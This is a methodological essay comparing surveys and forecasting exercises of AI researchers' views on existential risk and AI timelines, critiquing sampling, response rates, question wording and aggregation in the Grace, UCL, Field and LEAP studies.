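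Tahaei and colleagues argue that survey questions about AI carry Western assumptions to places where they may not fit. Eleven of the 44 papers they reviewed had no author from the country studied. Their own pilot had 282 usable responses from six countries, all from people fluent in English and recruited through one online platform, and they admit that this excluded people by design. Adapting a question to each culture can make it fit better, but it also makes the answers harder to compare. Local testing helps, and so does reporting that a question did not work somewhere instead of printing a number for it. Pollsters can also avoid calling a sample "global" when it includes only English speakers recruited through an online survey platform.

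Tahaei and colleagues also object that surveys take information from people without giving them power over its use, and that companies and governments can then cite a survey as proof that they consulted the public. Attitude surveys are on the fourth of eight rungs in a well-known scale of citizen participation. The objection seems right about how organisations use polls, since a company that has asked a thousand people about safety has not given them any say over a release. It is less convincing as a criticism of polling itself, because respondents who could revise the findings would be negotiating, and the result would no longer estimate what the public thinks. But Tahaei and colleagues also suggest letting affected people help choose a survey's topics and framing, which would improve the measurement as well. A few residents near a proposed data centre, for example, could have told Quinnipiac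 which reasons were missing from its list.

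## Surveying AI researchers

Nobody keeps a list of all AI researchers, so every team that surveys them has to build its own sampling frame. Most of the people in these frames never reply.

The two largest recent surveys seem to give conflicting results on existential risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The median respondent gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues ran the University College London (UCL) survey in June and July 2024 and published their analysis of 4,260 responses in March 2026. When they asked researchers what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk. One of the team summarised the survey in the UCL Centre for Responsible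 Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline also gives the answer, "Our survey suggests not".

### Why both results can be true

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The two answers need not conflict, just as voters can call extinction likely but rank other issues higher. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about criminals using AI for fraud, because she expects to see that this year. If every researcher were like her, the median in the first survey would be 5% and nobody in the second would name existential risk. The 97% who named another worry in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey could have held any view about how likely extinction is.

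The answers of Grace's own respondents suggest that many researchers do think this way. About half of them rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern. If Grace and colleagues had asked for a single top worry, they would probably have found something close to the London result.

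Both surveys also found that most researchers are optimistic. In London's survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. In Grace's survey, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet 48% of these optimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

The London figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 free-text answers and used 51 categories, so no category could be very large. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and existential risk came 16th with 3.4%. A separate category, "alignment and control", had 4.0%. It included worries that might or might not involve a catastrophe, such as high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests. One answer could go into as many as three categories (the shares add up to about 137%),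 so some people may be counted in both, and the share who mentioned either worry is between 4.0% and 7.4%. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment would raise it to 12% at most.

So the great majority of London's respondents did not name existential risk as their top worry, even on the most generous count. That supports O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint that public debate gives it more prominence than researchers do. But they go too far in concluding that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the question didn't define the term. "Our survey suggests not" is also too strong, since respondents could choose only one worry.

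### Why the median was 5% or 10%

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. In the first, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. In the second, they estimated the probability that this happens because people are unable to control advanced AI. The third was the first question with a limit of 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

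The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% may reflect only chance and rounding, though it looks like a mistake by the respondents, since extinction through losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. The underlying answers hardly differed. On the first question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and on the second 51% did. People like round numbers, so few choose anything between 5 and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. With 1,321 people answering the first question and 661 the second, chance alone could produce a gap of 4.7 points. To avoid this problem, a survey should report the share of respondents above several thresholds as well as the median.

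All three questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which fits the definition of existential risk but makes "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" a poor summary of the results. Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, acknowledges this problem when answering critics in the group's *FAQ*. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. A survey could measure how much by asking about the two outcomes separately.

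### Whom the surveys invited

Grace and colleagues' sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. O'Donovan and colleagues used arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They took 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories from January 2020 to February 2024, identified 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

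The two sampling frames define "AI researcher" differently. The conference list includes only people who published at the most competitive peer-reviewed venues that year. The arXiv list is broader. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, social scientists who study AI, and company researchers who post papers without submitting them to conferences. It may also include people who wrote one paper in 2020 and have since left the field. Three-quarters of London's respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Neither list covers researchers who publish nothing, which is a serious gap if companies keep more of their work secret.

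A team can check whether its sampling frame affects the results by comparing respondents from different parts of it. In 2022, Grace invited authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, she and her colleagues added four venues and found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. This makes it less likely that the choice of conferences explains the results, though it provides little evidence about people who only post on arXiv.

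The two teams also recruited respondents differently. Grace and colleagues first ran a pilot, offering $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two reminders, and their article does not include the wording of the invitation. Payment affects who replies as well as how many, because unpaid respondents take part mainly out of interest in the subject.

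### What counts as a response

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts reports 4% for the same survey. Both figures are correct, because the two teams count participants differently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite RR6, a definition from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that includes partly completed questionnaires. Their 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the survey. The 4% from AI Impacts is the share whose answers were analysed.

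| Stage | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | London survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15.0%) | Not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

When counted the same way, Grace and colleagues' response rate was two to four times London's, depending on the stage. Comparing their 15% with London's 7.6% understates the difference, because the 15% leaves out people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Grace and colleagues assigned most questions to only a random part of the sample, so few respondents answered every question. Critics have mistaken this for people skipping the three extinction questions, but about 95% of respondents answered one of them.

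The choice of denominator matters less here. Grace and colleagues left out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. If the same share of London's addresses (8%) had failed, its final rate would rise from 4.3% to 4.7%. The London team lost more by dropping 1,058 completed questionnaires, a fifth of the total. The only criteria the article gives for keeping a response are completion and a "yes" on the consent form. That would mean one in five people completed the survey without consenting, a surprisingly high share that deserves an explanation.

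A survey report should therefore give the count at every stage instead of a single rate. It should also give the number of people who answered the question that produced the headline result. In London, that number was 3,718, or 3.7% of the people invited.

### The worst case

Suppose that 15% of a population answers a survey and half of these respondents give extinction at least a 5% chance. (On the question about extremely bad outcomes, which almost all of Grace's respondents answered, the actual share was 58%.) The respondents who gave at least 5% make up 7.5% of the whole population. Nobody knows what the other 85% think. If none of them would have given 5% or more, the share in the population is 7.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 92.5%. With r as the response rate and p as the share among respondents, the limits are:

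lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The distance between the limits is always 1 − r, so a 15% response rate puts them 85 points apart however many people answered. The usual margin of error for 2,778 people is 1.9 points, but it covers only the error from random sampling, and Grace and colleagues invited everyone whose address they could find rather than a random sample. For the London survey, the worst-case limits on the share of researchers naming existential risk are 0.1% and 96%.

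Only these limits need no assumptions, but they allow for some implausible populations. For the true share to be as low as 7.5%, every concerned researcher (one who gives extinction at least a 5% chance) would have to have answered the survey, but only 8% of the others. It is more useful to calculate how the true share changes with how much more likely concerned researchers are to respond. If half of the respondents are concerned, and concerned researchers are k times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share is 1/(1 + k).

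| How likely concerned researchers are to respond, compared with the rest | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Nine times as likely | 10% |
| Three times as likely | 25% |
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| Half as likely | 67% |

The view that only a fringe of AI researchers takes extinction seriously requires assumptions close to those in the first row. If the median researcher really puts the chance of extinction at 5%, then concerned researchers must be at most slightly more likely than the rest to respond.

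### How much bias is likely

Grace's evidence that the bias is small is all indirect, since she can't ask the people who didn't answer, but some of it is strong. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the extinction questions. AI Impacts also considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The median answer in that case is still 5%.

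Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction appeared on the third, so some may have left because of what they read. But even if all of them would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% only from 50% to 42.5%. The 82% who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty.

The invitation didn't mention risk or extinction, so it was hard for researchers to accept or refuse based on their views about either. But it named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received a lot of press. Grace replies that different logos and affiliations made no systematic difference to response rates in 2022, though she concedes that this was not a careful experiment. Still, researchers who got an email about the future of AI progress probably thought more about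 the $50 payment and the 16 minutes the survey would take than about who was running it.

The best-known part of her defence is that respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans gave a median of 5%, the same as all respondents. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote a view on it, so this is good evidence that activists did not take over the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest. Even if all of them gave at least 5%, 44% of the other respondents would have done so too.

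But the comparison does not rule out bias in the other direction. Researchers who find talk of future AI silly may delete such invitations unread, and removing enthusiasts from the sample does not correct for their absence. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why through a link, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Among the reasons two of them gave were the effects they expected such research to have, such as advocacy for slowing AI. A small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. If all of those would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would be 46%. This is reassuring if the 10% is right, but there is very little evidence for that figure.

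Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people who worked in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. Most of these traits were only weakly related to people's answers. For example, 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents with an Asian undergraduate degree gave a higher median estimate, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would slightly raise the estimated risk.

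The gap between industry and academia gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Researchers in industry appear to have been a little more than half as likely to respond as the rest. If opinion about extinction affected response rates as much, in the direction the critics suspect, the true share of researchers who gave at least a 5% chance would be just over a third. Opinion could have mattered more than employer, but most of the people invited didn't know what the survey would ask. A third to 60% is therefore a reasonable range for the true share, though it rests on judgement rather than a formula. At the lower end of this range, the median researcher would give less than 5%. The survey is good evidence that at least a large minority of researchers publishing at these venues saw a chance of at least 5% in 2023, but weaker evidence that a majority did.

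A follow-up of non-respondents would narrow the range without relying on judgement. A team could draw a few hundred of them at random and offer them much more than $50, as AI Impacts suggests, or telephone them. If 60% of this group answered, only 40% of the original 85% would remain unknown, and the worst-case range would shrink from 85 points to 34, plus some sampling error. If the team sampled 300 people and paid $500 to each of the 180 who answered, the follow-up would cost $90,000. That expense would be justified for a survey quoted this often, and it is slightly less than the roughly $100,000 that Grace mentions for paying respondents in the main survey.

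### Objections to the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to the questions in Grace's survey than to who answered them. They argue that the survey treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that a probability from each researcher reveals very little about how varied and uncertain their views are. They also say the questions don't allow for other ways of thinking about risk.

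The last point is overstated, because Grace and colleagues asked about misinformation, inequality, authoritarian control and bias, let respondents add a concern of their own, and reported how widely the answers varied. The first point is stronger, because someone can know how to build a system without knowing what it will do to the world. Grace agrees that the numbers are unreliable as forecasts but defends the survey on two other grounds. The first is that the answers disprove the earlier claim that nobody in AI was worried, and the second is that every policy on AI rests on a guess about the future anyway. The first defence works even if every forecast is wrong, but the second helps only if researchers guess better than the people who would otherwise be guessing, which her survey can't establish.

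In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes a different objection. He thinks that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He declined to take part after reading the questions. A respondent who had never considered extinction may infer from the question that a serious answer must be above zero. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. Grace and colleagues could test Dietterich's objection by comparing the two halves' answers about extinction. If he is right, those who saw everyday risks first should give lower numbers.

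One question also told respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then asked how good or bad the result would be. Researchers who doubt that premise could reasonably object, but the premise does not explain the headline result. The three direct extinction questions did not include it, and their median answers were at least as high.

The London question allows only one worry, and people asked for one tend to name whatever comes to mind first, often something in the news. The survey also presented lists of possible benefits and harms, taken from a public poll. Respondents who had just read a list of everyday harms might be more likely to name one as their worry.

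Both teams have interests that readers should know about. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded its survey. Grace says that she has little reason to please anyone because funding for such work is easy to find, and that much of the survey's money went to respondents to reduce bias. Her answer addresses deliberate distortion but not the influence of the choice of questions. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and each team chose a question that was likely to make its own concern look important.

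Grace's criticisms of the London survey are partly out of date. She calls its population opaque, but the March 2026 article gives the repository, categories, dates and counts. Her complaint that it reports no effort to measure non-response bias still applies, because the team only acknowledges that respondents to such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Choosing the experts

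Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed other groups as well as published AI authors. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded his work. About 10% (111 people) responded. He asked how far they agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

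The groups differed most on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. Field's overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of "overstated". With the same group averages, a sample with equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, clearly on the other side. An average that combines several kinds of experts therefore depends largely on the proportion of each kind in the sample.

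The safety average also comes from very few people. All nine averages that Field reports for this group, such as 1.57, 1.86 and 4.71, are rounded multiples of one-seventh. Ten safety researchers took part, so only seven can have rated the statements. The same check works on any survey that reports averages of whole-number ratings for a small group. Seven people recruited mostly through one fellowship can show that a group with very different views exists, but not what safety researchers in general believe.

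Field hopes that splitting the sample by profession reduces the bias from who chose to respond. The split stops a surplus of safety researchers from shifting the academics' average, but it can't correct for concerned academics being more likely to respond than unconcerned ones. Grace and colleagues face the same problem.

He also found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts were less concerned, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with different aims would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. He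 also exaggerates the ignorance in the abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of the term. In the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Even so, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Those respondents may think the danger is real but gets too much attention. A survey with only one of these statements would have made researchers look either alarmed or dismissive.

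AI safety leaders give much higher probabilities than researchers as a whole. In a February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median was 25%, at least two and a half times the medians that Grace and colleagues found. The 28 months between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects who goes into the field. People who think the risk is high are more likely to make it their career, and they then spend years on the arguments for it. Self-selection would make their median a poor guide to the danger, while years of study would make it a better one, but a survey of people already in the field can't separate the two effects. Following young researchers from before they choose a specialism could show how much their estimates change afterwards.

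The median can also differ between surveys of what looks like the same population. Grace and colleagues cite another team's 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences Grace used in 2022. The median probability given to the same "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, against 5% in Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of researchers who work on language thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Only about 5% of that survey's target population took part. Calling an outcome plausible is a weaker claim than giving it a 5% chance, so one might have expected more than 36% to agree. The respondents' specialism, the question's wording or the low participation could explain the difference.

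Researchers should decide who counts as an expert before they see any answers, and they should base that decision on the purpose of the study. If the aim is to learn what the profession would support, it makes sense to survey the whole profession, including people who have never thought about extinction risk from AI. If the aim is to learn which arguments persuade the people who know them best, it makes sense to survey safety specialists and informed critics. Either way, the report should give each group's results separately.

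More recent results are hard to compare with these. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon". The latest published medians in that series are therefore three years old, and researchers' views can change in less time than that. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. The London answers were published in 2026 but date from 2024.

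Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted faster progress. Surveying different experts or offering different options could account for the whole increase. Field had already found that 49% of a small sample that included safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon" or never. The new figure is evidence that researchers have become more cautious only if the survey's sampling frame, response rate and wording are close to those of Grace's.

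## Asking experts for probabilities

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey estimated the probability of extinction partway through a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In a forecasting exercise, the organisers collect such estimates more carefully. They define an event, set a date and a rule for deciding whether it has happened, ask for a probability and the reasons behind it, combine the answers, and score them once they know the outcome. They can do all of this for questions about the next year or two, but they can't score answers about 2100, which is why people disagree so much about what the numbers are worth.

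### Defining, asking and scoring

The question "Will AI cause human extinction?" is too vague to score. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The threshold settles in advance whether an outcome with a few survivors counts. The question excludes a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control, so the answers don't cover all existential risk.

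A forecast's score can depend as much on the rule for deciding the outcome as on what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts to estimate when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who correctly expected governments to step in soon gets no credit for it.

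Forecasters' reasons help show whether they understood the question. When forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025, the research group Epoch AI checked whether they had confused annualised revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a year) with the year's total. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure and only two to the total, so misreading was probably not the main cause of the underestimates.

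The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' figure scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' scores 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, so only an average over many questions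 can show how good a forecaster is.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 23% chance can expect a score of 0.177 by saying so, 0.23 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%. Organisers combine forecasts because the average forecast never does worse than the forecasters' average score. If two people give 40% and 80% to something that happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, which averages 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

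None of this works yet for forecasts about 2100, because nobody knows the outcome, o. Even waiting until then might not show which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. If humanity survives, which has a 90% chance of happening, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001, so the less accurate forecaster gets the better score. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

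When an event is too distant for organisers to wait for the outcome, they have two substitutes. They can reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which encourages careful thought but can't correct a mistaken consensus. Or they can look for earlier events that bear on the distant one. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, about what would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for over a year. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk.

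Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But even the best of them, the asset-freezing question, reached only 3.6% of the maximum score for informativeness, so by these forecasters' own estimates, the next few years will settle very little.

### How the question moves the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about timelines (how soon AI will reach a given level) in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Within each group, half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities), and half gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years (fixed years). *How should we analyse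 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Respondents who were asked for the year when machines would have an even chance of mastering every task put it within 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability by a given date put it at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After processing the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years to an even chance from the first version of the question and 34 from the second. They don't know which is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and arrived at 2047. Asking for a year may suggest to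 respondents that the event is coming and only the date is uncertain.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first. Gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so chance does not explain them. Other differences between the questions might explain the gap. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers. Grace and colleagues could test whether the earlier questions matter by asking a random half of respondents about those four jobs before the task question.

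Most readers have seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is a poor summary of the survey, because other researchers from the same sample were asked nearly the same question and gave a date in the next century.

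### From answers to a curve

The date 2047 comes from a curve that no respondent saw, which shows the combined probability for every future year. Grace and colleagues made it by fitting a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This reduces the chance that it takes longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. When he replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

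The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years directly works badly because a few people write enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of mastering every task, respondents gave a median answer of 20 and a mean of 1,310. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but differences between small probabilities barely affect the result. If one forecaster says 10% and another goes from 1% to 0.1%, the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 3.2% and 1.0%. That method fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can reduce the combined figure to zero.

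Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation answers and took the median probability for each year. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Grace and colleagues' curve for tasks reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, though the choice has a large effect. His other innovation, showing how much respondents disagree, is easier to defend. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

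Pooling the two questions is harder to justify. The pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right, and it hides the most important finding, that the wording moved the date by decades. Adamczewski argues that without pooling, readers will pick whichever date suits them, and his count of citations suggests he is right. It still seems better to print both dates with their questions.

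### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people roughly monthly since June 2025 to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and a large group from the general public also answer the questions.

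The institute picked experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, so the panel is not a probability sample of any profession. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 of the 277 experts who responded worked at policy think tanks and 63 were computer scientists. This may matter less than it seems, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the kinds of expert. Individual experts disagreed much more, and their disagreement accounted for about half the total variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

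The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. On average, both groups raised their ratings modestly, the experts from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

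In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute's heading says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but it is easy to overlook the "if". An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so, makes 40%. The chance passes one half only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median answers may come from different people.)

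One short-term forecast already looks too cautious. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. At the start of the survey wave the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the wave closed, METR had measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

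The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. Experts gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The experts' medians were as follows.

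| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. A single figure for the risk also depends on how likely rapid progress is. LEAP had asked about that in its first wave, but there was a problem with the question.

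### A share reported as a probability

LEAP, which published its first results on 10 November 2025, asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 28% for "slow" progress and 23% for "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Readers quoted the second figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had not given the chance of either scenario.

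In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised the question for other reasons on 14 November and added this objection on 20 November. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The real chance might be 80 or 90%. The blogger titotal then raised the point with the institute.

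To see how much the difference matters, let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that this expert thinks will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that will choose it anyway if progress isn't. The share the expert should expect is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid (p) | 5% | 50% |
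| Share choosing "rapid" if it is (a) | 80% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | 20% | 6% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

The first expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 20% to say so even if it didn't, so her expected share is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.23. The second gives it a 50% chance but thinks most of his colleagues will be slow to admit it. He expects 40% to say it happened if it did and 6% if it didn't, so his expected share is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.06, also 0.23. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer, so both experts should answer 23%, even though the second thinks rapid progress is ten times as likely as the first does.

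The experts may not have answered the question as written, either. The scenarios took up most of three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. In a footnote, the institute's own writers described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. If the survey's writers mixed up the three versions, many respondents probably did too.

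By 2 December the institute had corrected its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and the report, which now says the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress matches the rapid scenario. The correction was right, because the sentence now matches the question. But the data are still ambiguous. Nobody knows how many of the experts were predicting a vote and how many were giving a probability, so the 23% should not be used as either.

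The institute defended asking about the panel with three arguments. First, people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count a vote, so the forecast can be scored. Second, an expert too stubborn to change his own verdict can still give an informative forecast of the panel's. Third, the institute's five main findings rested on much other evidence. The third point is fair, and titotal accepts it. The first is a good reason to include a question about the vote, but a poor reason to leave out a direct question about progress. As titotal suggests, LEAP could have asked for each expert's probability of rapid progress, then for the panel's most common answer, and then for how many panellists would agree with the expert if progress was rapid. The 2026 question on artificial general intelligence is partly an improvement because it asks for a probability. But it asks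 for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the answer still depends on what experts think of their colleagues.

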